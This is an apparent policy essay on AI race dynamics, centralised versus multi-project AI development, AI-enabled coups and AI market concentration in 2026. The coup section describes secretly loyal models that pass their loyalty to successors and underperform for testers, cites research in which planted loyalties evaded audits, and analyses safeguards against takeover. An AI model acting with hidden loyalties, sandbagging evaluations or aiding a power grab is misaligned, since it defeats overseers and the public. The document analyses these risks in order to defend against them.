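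In the equilibria they mainly study, the firms race when the risk is low and hold back when it is high. At intermediate levels, they may do either. Secrecy makes restraint harder here, because a firm can build up a lead before its rival notices and responds. The two models are compatible, since telling companies exactly how close their competitors are may encourage recklessness, while letting them verify that a competitor has paused may help them pause too.

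However, self-interest may lead to restraint only when the risk of disaster is very high. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) analyses a simplified game in which each of two players is either always safe or always unsafe. Mutual safety is stable only when unsafe play has at least about a 52 percent chance of ending in disaster, and mutual unsafe play is also stable until that chance reaches about 92 percent. The exact figures depend on the game's payoffs, but they illustrate why a shared fear of disaster may be too weak to stop a race.

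A rule that binds everyone could work at much lower levels of risk. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models the period between AI that automates programming and AI that surpasses the best scientists. Each lab decides how much of its compute to use for making its AI more capable. Going faster leaves less time for safety research but improves the lab's chance of winning a commercial prize.

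A lab in this model accepts one more month of delay only if the month reduces the total hazard by at least

N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π

Here *N* is the number of labs, *r* is the monthly discount on future gains, κ is the advantage from arriving a month earlier, and π is the prize's share of everything at stake. With three labs and Gan's chosen values, this comes to 8.3 percent a month. Labs acting together would accept the delay for 0.25 percent, because they would count the whole danger and gain nothing by taking the prize from each other.

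| Arrangement in Gan's model | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Two racing labs | 53% |
| Three racing labs | 75% |
| Four or five racing labs | 81% |
| Three labs under a common rule on speed | 6% |

These figures are illustrations, not forecasts. Gan takes the 75 percent as an assumption from a scenario by the AI Futures Project and fits the rest of the model to it. The comparison is still useful, since removing one of three labs lowers the modelled risk by 22 percentage points, while a common rule lowers it by 69 and keeps all three labs. If *N* is 1, the formula reduces to *r*, so a lone lab with no foreign rival would choose the slow pace without a rule requiring it. This is the strongest argument for a single project, but the model leaves out the danger of giving one organisation so much power.

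Gan also finds that the race would disappear if every lab published its capability findings immediately, because no lab could then get ahead. In practice, labs publish late and leave things out, and foreign rivals can also read what they publish.

### Each project as another chance of disaster

In the 2013 model, only the winner can cause a disaster, so extra teams do harm only by making the winner less careful. Gan's main results likewise hold the industry's total hazard constant at any given speed. But every project able to build a dangerous system may add another chance for something to go wrong. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) connects this with the "unilateralist's curse", in which the least cautious developer may decide the outcome for everybody when developers disagree about what is safe.

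If each of *n* projects has an independent probability *p* of causing a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each project independently carries a 5 percent risk, the overall risk is 5 percent with one project and 22.6 percent with five. If oversight cuts each project's risk to 1 percent, the overall risk with five projects falls to 4.9 percent, slightly below the risk from one unsupervised project.

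That comparison favors the five projects, however, because a single project with the same oversight would have a risk of only 1 percent. The calculation supports having several projects only if having several helps make the oversight work, for instance because experts at one company find faults in another's models. Oversight may also achieve less than it seems to. In Gan's model, when every lab must spend 25 percent of its compute on safety instead of 5, the labs respond by racing faster. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 54 percent, compared with 6 percent under a common rule on speed.

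The 22.6 percent figure assumes that the projects fail independently, but they may share weaknesses. They use similar methods and data, and Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues mention research suggesting that different language models develop similar internal representations. If the 5 percent came entirely from one flaw common to all five projects, the chance of a disaster would be 5 percent. If two projects never failed together, it would be 25 percent, so assuming independence gives a number near the top of the possible range. But a common flaw would also leave no sound system to help contain the flawed ones.

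Projects also affect each other's risks. Competition may raise *p* at every project, while a warning or discovery at one may lower it at others. If each of five projects had an independent 40 percent chance of finding a reliable way to control its AI, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 92 percent. But that success would help the world only if the method reached the other projects in time and they were willing to use it.

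The risk also depends on how many projects have to fail to cause a catastrophe. If one uncontrolled system is enough, the 22.6 percent figure applies. But if the danger is that a project's leaders use its AI to seize power, the other four projects may be able to stop them. If a takeover required at least three of the five to fail, and each failed independently with a probability of 5 percent, the chance would be about 0.1 percent, compared with 5 percent for a single project. Whether five projects seem safer than one therefore depends on whether someone is more worried about losing control of AI or about a coup.

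### Designs that centralise only part of the work

Some proposals try to avoid the race without giving one organisation all the power. Forethought describes a single project that builds the models. Many companies would then fine-tune them (train them further for particular uses) and compete to sell access, so customers would still have a choice of supplier. Rules could also limit the project's profits and stop it from lobbying politicians or investing in media companies.

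Davidson finds a stricter version promising. The project would do only pre-training, the initial training that gives a model its general abilities, along with safety tests and the further training needed for its own research. More than five companies would then adapt the models and sell access to them. No Western competitor could carry out larger pre-training runs, so there would be no race over them. Monitors would keep the project out of every other business, preventing it from charging customers monopoly prices or using its AI to influence public opinion.

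The project would still have the most capable models before anyone else, including AI agents to help with its research. Its monitors would need to distinguish ordinary research from preparations for seizing power. The companies would depend on it to supply them all on equal terms, and whoever appointed the monitors could put pressure on everyone.

Dividing the work between the project and the companies at the end of pre-training has also become harder. Goldstein and Salib say that models now improve mainly through reinforcement learning, which comes later. If the companies did that work, they could start racing again at that stage, but if the project did it, it would take over much more of what makes a model valuable.

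Splitting the work affects who pays for safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models one provider that supplies many competing firms. Competition encourages the firms to invest in safety but reduces the profits that pay for it. The provider's investment makes every firm's product safer, so its return grows with the number of firms. The firms invest less when the provider invests more, but the total does not fall. This supports putting much of the safety work in the central project. In the model, however, the provider's fees also increase safety investment, so a project that could not make money might need public funding to invest as much.

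A mixed design can also start from several projects. Forethought suggests that they might need a central body's approval before training a significantly more capable model. Another option is to limit the leader's advantage by requiring it to sell cheap access to models close to its best, or to sell competitors the weights of models trained with a tenth as much effective compute as its best, a measure that also counts improvements in method. Both would preserve rival centres of expertise, but only if some authority could overrule the leading company.

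### Why several centres of power might matter in themselves

A single project would face a philosophical objection even if it were safe and well run. If one organisation could overpower everyone else, other people would live at its discretion, however well it treated them. The philosopher Philip Pettit calls this domination, and compares it to the position of a slave with a kind master, who is still a slave even if the master never interferes. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues borrow Pettit's idea when they make "order without domination" one of their tests of a stable society.

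A more practical argument is that a project that no longer needed the cooperation of customers, employees or allies would lose one of its main reasons to behave decently, and would attract people who wanted that freedom. Forethought adds that with a single project, fewer people would have a chance to explore different kinds of future. These arguments favour having more than one project, but they don't show that six are better than three, and they fail if the projects collude.

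Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues want to combine scattered checks with central ones, as James Madison did in designing the US constitution. Communities could refuse to allow an AI system in their area, and officials' permission to let AI make decisions would expire unless renewed. Open-source, public and private developers would all build models. At the centre, an independent body could demand documents and impose penalties, and the law would bar AI from some decisions, perhaps including criminal sentences and asylum claims.

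They argue that each kind of check fails on its own, because scattered authorities can undercut each other's standards and a central authority's mistakes can affect everyone. They therefore want power to move towards the centre when AI advances quickly and creates system-wide risks, and away from it when the rules become too rigid. Centralised power is difficult to take back. They suggest agreeing on triggers in advance, such as a measure of market concentration, but set no thresholds, and an authority that gained power in an emergency may dispute that the emergency is over.

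### What decentralisation needs in order to work

Cosmos Institute's *When Decentralization Fails* criticises activists who want communities to own and run small AI models instead of those built by large companies. It is often unclear which community should decide, or how to stop an organised minority from taking over its meetings. Someone would have to pay for the computing, set technical standards, settle disputes over data, and protect the arrangement from richer competitors. The Institute argues that communities lack the money, skill and legal authority to do this by voluntary agreement. It also objects that larger models may produce public benefits that small ones cannot.

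The essay proposes an alternative to a single project, drawing on the work of Elinor Ostrom, a political economist who studied how people share fisheries, forests and irrigation systems. In Valencia, farmers' associations divide the water in each canal and watch for cheating among their own members. A tribunal above them, which has met every Thursday for at least five centuries, settles disputes between communities. The tribunal provides the basic rules and leaves daily management to the farmers.

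A medical licensing body could refuse to certify practices that use an unsafe AI tool, an insurer could charge those practices more, and a public purchaser could decline to buy the tool. A developer would have to satisfy all of them, not just win over one regulator. But these institutions have their own interests, and a profession might call a system unsafe because it threatens members' jobs.

They also have power only over how AI is used. The Cosmos Institute concedes that no number of them can undo the concentration of frontier development in a handful of labs. It leaves securing model weights and limiting dangerous capabilities to states, acting alone or together. A lab that kept its best model for its own research would not need a hospital's approval or an insurer's cover, and only an authority with power over the lab itself could stop it.

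## How a small group could seize power and which safeguards would stop it

Coups, in which a small group illegally seizes power, have always depended on many people outside the group. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that advanced AI could end this dependence, even in established democracies. The report considers AI that surpasses the best human experts at weapons design, strategy, persuasion and hacking, and that can control robots able to replace soldiers. Such systems were still some way off when the report appeared.

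### Why coups have needed many people

In a military coup, officers use their troops to remove the government. Soldiers or other elites removed governments in more than 200 coups between 1950 and 2010. In an executive coup, a leader already in office removes the checks on that office one by one, as happened in Venezuela.

In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson draws on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power* to explain how military coups work. Soldiers don't want to fight each other, so each tries to end up on the winning side. The plotters try to convince the whole army that they have already won. They might capture a radio station, announce that the senior generals support them, and count on nobody contradicting them. A tenth of the forces may be enough if the rest do nothing because they are unsure what their colleagues think.

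A coup needs few fighters, but many people have to go along with it. Soldiers in mature democracies expect each other to uphold the constitution, and few would believe an announcement that a coup had succeeded. Even successful plotters need civil servants and workers to cooperate afterwards. Davidson mentions a military regime in Ghana that handed power back after discontent spread through society.

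AI could remove both obstacles. The group would not have to persuade robots, and automated workers could keep the government and economy running through a general strike. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), which covers AI systems used inside companies, likewise predicts that a coup using highly advanced AI would need only a small group.

### AI workforces that obey one leader

Suppose an army buys robot soldiers during a crisis, and the head of state insists that the robots obey their commander-in-chief. The developer trains them to follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody decides which takes priority if they conflict. The robots may then carry out an illegal order that human soldiers would have refused. In civilian government, obedient AI could replace officials who might have resigned or alerted the press, and could give a leader enough staff to enforce minor laws against every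 political opponent.

Davidson notes that a president can take each of these steps openly and defend it in public. He adds that the US constitution, written without robot armies in mind, may not clearly forbid one that answers only to the president.

Competition among developers does little to stop a small group from seizing power and may make it easier. The buyer decides whom the systems should obey, and a supplier that insists on legal limits can lose the contract to one that doesn't. Davidson thinks a few separate companies would be in a weak position to refuse a government that demanded models without safeguards. Military rivalry between countries adds to the danger, because an army that fears falling behind may automate before anyone has worked out a safe chain of command.

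### Models with secret loyalties

The head of an AI company has no official authority over an army, so seizing power from that position would probably depend on secret loyalties in AI systems. An executive whose AI systems did all the research could order them to make the next generation of models secretly loyal. That generation could do the same to its successors, until some of them were helping to design or run weapons. The army might not test any of these models until years after the crucial tampering.

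Some evidence suggests that hidden loyalties are possible. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, planted narrow loyalties in small models and found that outside tests mostly missed them, while screening the training data flagged poisoned examples. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* reports a milder case, in which a frontier model already in public use systematically consulted one person's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. Both cases fall far short of a model that could plan a coup and pass its loyalty on.

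*How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* treats secret loyalty as an integrity problem, where the goal is to prevent secret changes to the weights, training data or training equipment. Protection against theft is not enough, because an insider who can't copy a model may still be able to alter it.

Davidson points out that a plotter would also risk someone finding the hidden loyalty years later by running a better test on a stored copy of the model. Modern armies would use hundreds of specialised systems, and it may be very hard to keep hidden control of all of them while contractors review the designs.

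Competition helps more against secretly loyal AI than against openly obedient AI. Two companies that train their models separately can examine each other's for secret loyalties, and an army can use each company's systems to monitor the other's. But the companies need to be close in ability, since a weak developer may not recognise what a much stronger one has hidden. They also have to let a rival inspect their most valuable product, which they are unlikely to do unless a customer or a law requires it.

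### Capabilities that only a few people can use

If everyone had equally good AI for strategy and hacking, different groups could keep each other in check. The danger comes when a few people have far better systems than everyone else. They might hack an army's robots, disabling some and using the rest, or build their own weapons in automated factories. Raising a private army has always taken many people and a long time, so somebody would notice, but an automated factory would have no workers to report what it was making. A politician could use the same advantage to win elections and find gaps in constitutional protections.

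Competition only partly reduces this danger. With several strong developers, no company has the best systems to itself, and each has a reason to sell good models widely. But companies are unlikely to sell their most dangerous military or hacking capabilities to the public. Competition also doesn't stop a chief executive from demanding a private version without safeguards or monitoring, or ensure that employees keep access to the newest models once AI does the research.

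Exclusive access also makes the other dangers worse. Someone with far better AI researchers could give a model a loyalty that others can't detect. That model could then use its full abilities for that person while deliberately performing worse for everyone else, including its testers.

### Published rules on what AI may be ordered to do

A developer can describe how its models should behave in a document called a model spec, and train the models to follow it. Forethought proposes that the spec require models to obey the law and refuse to help anyone plant a secret loyalty in a model or get around a company's security. Other rules would bar government AI from serving a party's interests and prevent any one person from commanding enough military AI for a coup. An army could keep lower-ranking human officers in charge of small groups of robots, so that a general attempting a coup would still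 have to persuade those officers. Alternatively, any large operation could require approval from several officials.

Publishing the document lets outsiders see whom a model is supposed to obey and test whether it obeys them. For military systems, Forethought proposes showing the full text to several trusted bodies and giving the public a redacted version. A company can also write limits on use into its contracts with a government, and the government can't change those limits alone.

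The law is often least clear in a constitutional crisis, when a coup is most likely. Models that deferred to a supreme court would let the judges seize power. Forethought considers having models predict what the judges would say if they were acting in good faith, but admits that this is harder to define. Daniel Filan, who interviewed Davidson for AXRP, worried instead that an automated state might follow the law too rigidly. The United States, for example, began with an illegal break from Britain. Davidson agreed that even a careful version of a rule that models follow the law could lock in too much.

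Some dangerous requests look like ordinary work. For example, people have to find a software flaw before they can fix it or exploit it. Forethought suggests that developers could allow such work by default but keep records for several people to review later.

Rules trained into a model offer no protection if an executive can switch to a model trained without them. Forethought therefore proposes requiring several people's approval to use such models and having different teams control different stages of training. A developer can also record a digital fingerprint of the finished weights and check regularly that the weights still match it. Davidson adds that companies could deposit a copy of each model with a secure outside body, so that a plotter couldn't destroy the evidence before better tests arrived.

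### Sharing capabilities without giving them to everyone

If a president used a superhuman legal adviser to stretch emergency powers, legislators and judges with the same adviser might recognise the plan and prepare a response. Independent evaluators with access to the best AI researchers could search for secret loyalties with tools as good as those used to hide them. Forethought wants such bodies to have the same level of access as the head of state and the developer's executives. In the legislature, members of every major party would have it. In a December 2025 interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi, Hadshar also favoured giving several branches of government the best systems.

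Access to a model is much less useful without the compute to run it. If the president's office can run a million copies of an AI adviser and a parliamentary committee can run ten, the committee has far less help. A court that sees a coup coming still needs officials and soldiers, human or AI, to obey its ruling.

An obvious objection is that wider access could help terrorists, criminals and hostile states. Forethought accepts this and recommends different treatment for different capabilities:

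| Capability | Who should have it |
|---|---|
| Strategy and general office work | The public where possible, otherwise many independent bodies |
| Hacking | People securing critical systems first, others later |
| AI research | Employees on several teams, auditors and evaluators |
| Weapons design | Few users, with several government bodies overseeing them |

Forethought most strongly opposes letting just one person or group use a dangerous capability. Denying it to everyone is safe only if nobody can get around the restrictions, because the first person who did would become the only user.

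Davidson also thinks AI-enabled coups are a more serious danger than AI-enabled terrorism, because many people want more power but very few want to kill everyone. That argument is reasonable for biological weapons but less convincing for hacking, since plenty of criminals want money. Each additional user also gives hackers another account to break into. Developers can limit the damage by letting outside organizations use a model over a monitored connection without giving them the weights.

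### Buying from several suppliers

Forethought recommends that armies buy AI from several independent providers, so that one company's secret loyalty is not enough for a coup. In an invented example, an army has three suppliers, each with a 10 percent chance of being compromised, and serious harm requires at least two compromised suppliers. The chance of this is

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028

or 2.8 percent, compared with 10 percent for a single supplier. As with the risks from separate AI projects, the calculation assumes that the failures are independent.

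If the suppliers all adapt the same base model and the whole risk comes from a loyalty hidden in it, the chance of harm is 10 percent again. Forethought warns about this, and adds that having three weapons manufacturers offers little protection if the same company's AI designed all their products.

A common owner has a similar effect. If one person controls two of the suppliers and would compromise both or neither, a single decision is enough to cause harm.

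| Arrangement | Chance of harm |
|---|---|
| One supplier | 10% |
| Three independent suppliers, harm needs two | 2.8% |
| The same, but a shared source has a 5% chance of compromising all three | 5.8% |
| All the risk comes from a common base model | 10% |
| One owner controls two of the three and compromises both or neither | 10% |
| Three independent suppliers, harm needs only one | 27.1% |

Each supplier's own risk is 10 percent in every row. Even a partly shared weakness removes much of the benefit, so a buyer would have to investigate who owns each supplier, which models it builds on and which AI tools it uses.

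The last row is the most worrying. Davidson says a coup might succeed if 10 percent of an army's AI systems were secretly loyal to the plotters and the other 90 percent responded to the confusion by doing nothing. One compromised supplier could then be enough, so buying from three suppliers instead of one would nearly triple the risk. Buying from several suppliers therefore helps only if the uncompromised systems can stop the compromised ones.

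Davidson suggests, for example, that one company's AI could control a robot while another's could shut it down. If each company has an independent 10 percent chance of being compromised, the chance that both are is 1 percent. However, a plotter who controlled the shutdown system could use it to disable the defenders. Forethought also proposes a simple off-switch under human control that doesn't depend on an AI model's judgement.

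Having several AI suppliers offers no protection against a head of state who requires in every contract that the systems obey the head of state personally. Preventing that takes rules on military command and people willing to enforce them.

### When the overseers are allies of the powerful

In *AI-enabled coups*, an online discussion of the report, one reader said that leaders who took the danger seriously might respond cynically by appointing their own allies to supervise the AI companies, so that any coup would at least come from their side. Another reader called this "just doing a coup before someone else does."

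One reply was that allies can turn on each other and only one small group can win, so it is safer to join everyone else in preventing any coup. Forethought similarly argues that people who don't know who will be in a position to seize power all have an interest in protection against a coup, however powerful they are now. But this will persuade only leaders who are still uncertain. Someone who already controls the best AI has much less reason to agree, so it is important to adopt safeguards early.

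Forethought also argues that a leader can't remove every safeguard alone. Changing a contract requires the other party's consent, and ending transparency would harm other powerful people, who might resist. Many potential plotters may also be opportunists who would never start unless they happened to get the chance.

These replies are reasonable, but they assume the overseers are independent. A court, an evaluator and a legislative committee that all owe their positions to one person may fail together. Giving opposition parties and perhaps foreign governments access, as Forethought suggests, would help more than adding another overseer chosen by the same leader.

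### A forecast without a direct precedent

Davidson admits there is little precedent for a company seizing power in its own country. American fruit companies helped arrange coups in poor countries, but Davidson knew of no arms manufacturer that had used its weapons to take over a government. Manufacturers have lacked soldiers and shared the market with other suppliers. AI could provide the soldiers, and the number of leading developers might fall to three or fewer.

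In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Davidson responded to the charge that using AI to seize power is science fiction by saying that military coups have been common wherever people could get away with them. This is good evidence that some people will try to seize power if they have the chance, but much weaker evidence about whether AI will give them that chance.

Asked how likely an AI-enabled coup is in the United States, Davidson guessed 10 percent and called the number "very made up." Part of the reasoning was that a plot might have two doubtful steps, each with a 40 percent chance, which gives 16 percent. Davidson then wondered whether the estimate should be higher because a company and a president offer separate routes to a coup. The guess is too rough for a government to use in deciding how much to spend on prevention.

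*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that a convincing account of catastrophe has to explain how concentrated power becomes harmful and why the usual means of correction fail. Forethought does much of this by identifying people who have stopped past coups, such as soldiers who refused orders and employees who reported a plot, and explaining how AI could replace them. Researchers can test some of the remaining steps, including whether a model's loyalty carries over to the next generation.

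The analysis is less useful for changes that involve no plot. Hadshar told Qureshi that gradual developments could also leave a small elite in control of political and economic decisions. Training models to refuse illegal orders would do little to prevent this if every step was legal.

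## How concentrated AI development is today

Power can concentrate gradually without anyone plotting it, and some of that concentration should be visible in ordinary market figures. In late 2026, customers can choose among more than a dozen developers of capable models, but those developers depend on far fewer chip designers and data-centre owners.

### Chips

Epoch AI counts AI chips from five designers: Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei. It adds different chips together by converting them into H100-equivalents, a unit based on Nvidia's H100 chip. The conversion uses each chip's rated top speed, which may overstate or understate its value for a particular job. The world had more than 15 million H100-equivalents by January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) puts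 Nvidia's sales at over 13 million by the end of 2025. These are separate estimates, so they don't give an exact share, but Nvidia clearly supplied most of the total.

Huawei is the main Chinese designer of AI chips. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) forecasts that Huawei will produce about a twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia and is unlikely to catch up because of US export controls.

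Four or five customers brought in about half of Nvidia's data-centre revenue between 2024 and 2026, according to Epoch AI. Google and Amazon are among the biggest buyers and also design their own chips, so they have an alternative to Nvidia that a start-up lacks.

### Data centres and the cloud

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI, whose data don't cover every owner. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) projected in June that the largest cloud companies would invest $770 billion in 2026 and over $1 trillion in 2027.

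OpenAI rents AI chips mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic rents them mainly from Amazon, Google, SpaceX and CoreWeave. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used the equivalent of 1.74 million Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2025, about four and a half times as many as a year earlier. Anthropic's use grew from about 209,000 to over a million in the same period. Together they used no more than about a fifth of the world total, though Epoch AI thinks the top labs may take a much larger share within a few years. Usage is a better guide than ownership to who can train a large model, but the companies that own the chips could refuse to renew a lease.

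Sales of cloud services look less concentrated than ownership of AI chips. Businesses spent $168 billion on cloud infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. Haranas (2026), in *Cloud Market Share Q3*, reports the sellers' shares, as estimated by Synergy Research Group:

| Company | Third quarter of 2025 | Third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 29% | 26% |
| Microsoft | 20% | 19% |
| Google | 13% | 16% |
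| Oracle | 3% | 4% |
| Alibaba | 4% | 4% |

Competition authorities often summarise market shares with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which adds up their squares:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

On the Herfindahl-Hirschman index of market concentration, a monopoly scores 10,000 and ten equal firms score 1,000. The five companies in the table contributed 1,435 points in 2025 and 1,325 in 2026, and the smaller sellers add only a few dozen. Under the 2023 US merger guidelines, a market is highly concentrated above 1,800, so by this test the cloud market is only moderately concentrated and became slightly less so during the year.

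However, these shares measure revenue rather than control of hardware. Anthropic entered the ranking with 2 percent even though its partners own nearly all the chips it uses. Meta, one of the five largest owners of AI computing power, doesn't appear in it. The figures also include ordinary business computing that has little to do with AI.

China's largest data centers are much smaller than America's. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, studied satellite images of a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia. They counted the cooling units on four buildings and calculated how much heat these could remove, which implied about 286 megawatts of computing equipment. They used Huawei's chip sales to estimate which chips were inside.

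Cottier and Bye estimated that Horinger, a data centre in China, had 81,000 H100-equivalents in operation, with a 90 percent chance that the true number was between 36,000 and 141,000. Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee, has about 14 times as much computing power as the central estimate. Even the top of the range would be only about an eighth of Colossus 2. Comparing two sites doesn't measure the gap between the two countries, but Cottier and Bye found only two other Chinese sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger.

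### Leading models and their followers

Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent testing company, combines nine tests into an Intelligence Index that gives equal weight to office work, coding, science and general knowledge. The scores below come from October and November 2026.

| Model | Developer | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 65 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | about 62 |
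| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | 60 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (October) | Moonshot AI | 46 |
| Best models with weights already released (October) | DeepSeek and Z.ai | 32 |

Three developers were within about five points of each other. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* compares models from 16 developers and gives a median score of 40 for models in the same price range as the leader. Scores also rise quickly. Claude Opus 5.5 had led with 58 in late October.

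The size of a gap in points depends heavily on the choice of tests. The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, trailed the leader by 3 points on the previous version of the index and by 12 on the new one, which relies more on questions that developers can't see in advance. Moonshot had promised to release the model's weights but had not yet done so. The model ranked first on one coding test, but on a test of scientific research tasks it scored 34 percent to the leader's 63.

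The ranking also uses the most expensive settings. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58 at about $10 per task but only 35 at about $1. The index therefore measures the best a developer can offer, and many customers buy something cheaper.

AI users can get more for their money than before. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) found that GPT-6.2 Sol matched an older OpenAI model, GPT-6 Astra, at about 15 percent of the cost per task. But the best model, Claude Fable 5.2, is expensive, at $26.54 per task.

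### How far open-weight models lag

Another way to compare models is by time. If an open-weight model reaches a score today that a closed model first reached three months ago, it is three months behind. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) used this method and found the best open-weight model 93 days behind in early December 2026. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* collects estimates for different skills, and *How far behind are open models?* compares results from 17 tests, eight of them private.

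| What is compared | Lag | Source |
|---|---|---|
| General ability, December 2026 | 93 days | Raschka |
| General ability, January to May 2026 | 4 months | Epoch AI |
| General ability, October 2025 | 3 months | Epoch AI |
| Hacking and cyber-defence, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months | Epoch AI |
| Understanding photos of furniture assembly, September 2026 | 7 months | Epoch AI |
| Public tests | 4 to 6 months | *How far behind are open models?* |
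| Private tests | 8 to 10 months | *How far behind are open models?* |

The lag on private tests may be longer because developers can train on public test questions, deliberately or by accident. A buyer with unusual tasks will probably see a lag closer to the one on private tests.

In *The End of the Foundation Model Era*, Grogan (2026) claimed in March that open models had reached frontier performance and that expensive training no longer gave a lasting advantage. But the best open-weight model in the October index scored 26 points below the leader, which contradicts the first claim. Many customers don't need a model as good as the leader, however. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judged that GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 could do much of the coding work that Anthropic had built its revenue on.

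Both of those models are Chinese. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind in Raschka's comparison, nearly twice the lag of the Chinese leader. In November 2026 the Republican chairs of two House committees reported that American start-ups and large companies were adopting Chinese models because they were cheap, capable and easy to customise. Their report named Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor, and warned that removing the models later would take years, according to *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* in The Record. These examples show that well-known firms have adopted Chinese models, but not what share of American companies has switched.

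If Chinese developers fell behind, open-weight models would become a weaker alternative for everyone. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, these developers are close to the frontier because they used smuggled Nvidia chips, rented chips abroad, and trained their models on the outputs of American ones. In November 2026 the US government and the American labs moved to block all three. Following the leaders cheaply may therefore depend on access that the leaders and their government can withdraw.

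### Choice for customers and control over supply

Developers sell to users directly and through cloud companies. Epoch AI estimates that about $1 billion of Anthropic's $4.5 billion revenue in 2025 came from customers who used its Claude models through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. The cloud companies kept about $360 million. OpenAI received 20 percent of the revenue from its models hosted by Microsoft until a renegotiation in April 2026 ended that share. Customers can choose among several developers' models in one cloud catalogue, but a single cloud company controls that route to all of them.

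Even a customer who deals with every developer directly can compare only the models they sell. In December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement that unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Prices and product rankings would not have revealed that ability. The lag of open-weight models is also measured only against released models. If a leader used its best model internally for three months before selling it, a follower that seemed 93 days behind would be about six months behind.

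The number of suppliers also shows little about who could cut others off, because several suppliers may rent from the same landlord or operate under the same government. An investigator would need leases, licences and supply contracts, as well as sales figures, to find these shared dependencies.

### What competition authorities have done

Authorities have plenty of laws to work with. *AI and Market Concentration* (Von Thun, Radsch and Nie) recommends using merger control against harmful partnerships, older antitrust statutes against abuses, and the newer digital-market laws in the EU and UK to act before harm occurs. It also recommends breaking up some companies and treating cloud computing as a public utility.

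In 2024 and 2025, however, reviews of the main AI partnerships mostly ended without any remedy:

| Authority | Deal | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| UK Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) | Microsoft's hiring of most of the staff of Inflection, an AI start-up | Treated as a merger and cleared, September 2024 |
| UK CMA | Amazon's partnership with Anthropic | Outside the merger rules, September 2024 |
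| UK CMA | Google's partnership with Anthropic | Outside the merger rules, November 2024 |
| UK CMA | Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI | Outside the merger rules, March 2025 |
| European Commission | Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI | No acquisition of control, 2024 |
| European Commission | Microsoft and Inflection | Dropped after member states withdrew their requests for a review, September 2024 |
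| US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI, and Amazon's and Google's with Anthropic | Staff report with no orders, January 2025 |

Merger law mostly covers deals that give one company control or strong influence over another. A cloud company can buy a large stake in a developer and become its main supplier without meeting that test. The CMA, for example, believed that Microsoft had materially influenced OpenAI since 2019, but did not believe that this influence had grown into control. The FTC's staff warned that such partnerships could limit rivals' access to computing and engineers, make it harder for developers to switch suppliers, and give the cloud companies sensitive information. Such a warning helps later investigators but does not change the companies' contracts.

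Authorities have gone further on cloud services. In July 2025, a CMA inquiry found that competition in the UK cloud market was not working well and recommended that the CMA consider special rules for Amazon and Microsoft. In November 2025, the European Commission opened investigations into whether both companies' cloud services should face the stricter duties of the EU's Digital Markets Act. Both steps could lead to rules set in advance, like those Narechania and Sitaraman favour.

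The American search case against Google illustrates why many people prefer that approach. The Justice Department sued in 2020 and won, but the court did not decide on remedies until September 2025. In that time, GPT-4 was released and became outdated. The court refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser, but it ordered Google to share some search data and banned exclusive deals to distribute its products, including the Gemini app. *Google decision demonstrates need to overhaul competition policy for AI era* (Wheeler and Baer, 2025) uses the case to argue for more forward-looking policy, and *Too little, too late* (Baer and Wheeler, 2026) argues that enforcement after the fact can't keep pace with technology markets.

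The ban on exclusive deals may help rival assistants reach users, but these decisions contributed little to the choice customers had by late 2026. That choice was due much more to investors' willingness to pay for more developers and data centres, and that willingness could change faster than any law.

### What a downturn could do

In *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger*, Wheeler (2026) warns that an AI collapse like those in the railway industry could let the dominant firms absorb their rivals unless regulators act first. The best-known railway crash began in 1873 with the failure of Jay Cooke's bank. The crash bankrupted more than a hundred American railroads and started a five-year depression, according to *By 1873, The Railroad Boom Had Built Some Of The Largest Fortunes* (Tiarsmith, 2026).

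The same thing could happen in AI. If investors withdrew, a developer that depends on new investment would run short of money, while Google or Microsoft could keep funding AI from their other businesses. The developer might then sell itself, or give its cloud supplier shares in place of unpaid computing bills. Competition law offers limited protection, because authorities may approve a merger when the weaker company would otherwise close. A larger company could also hire the developer's staff, as Microsoft did with Inflection.

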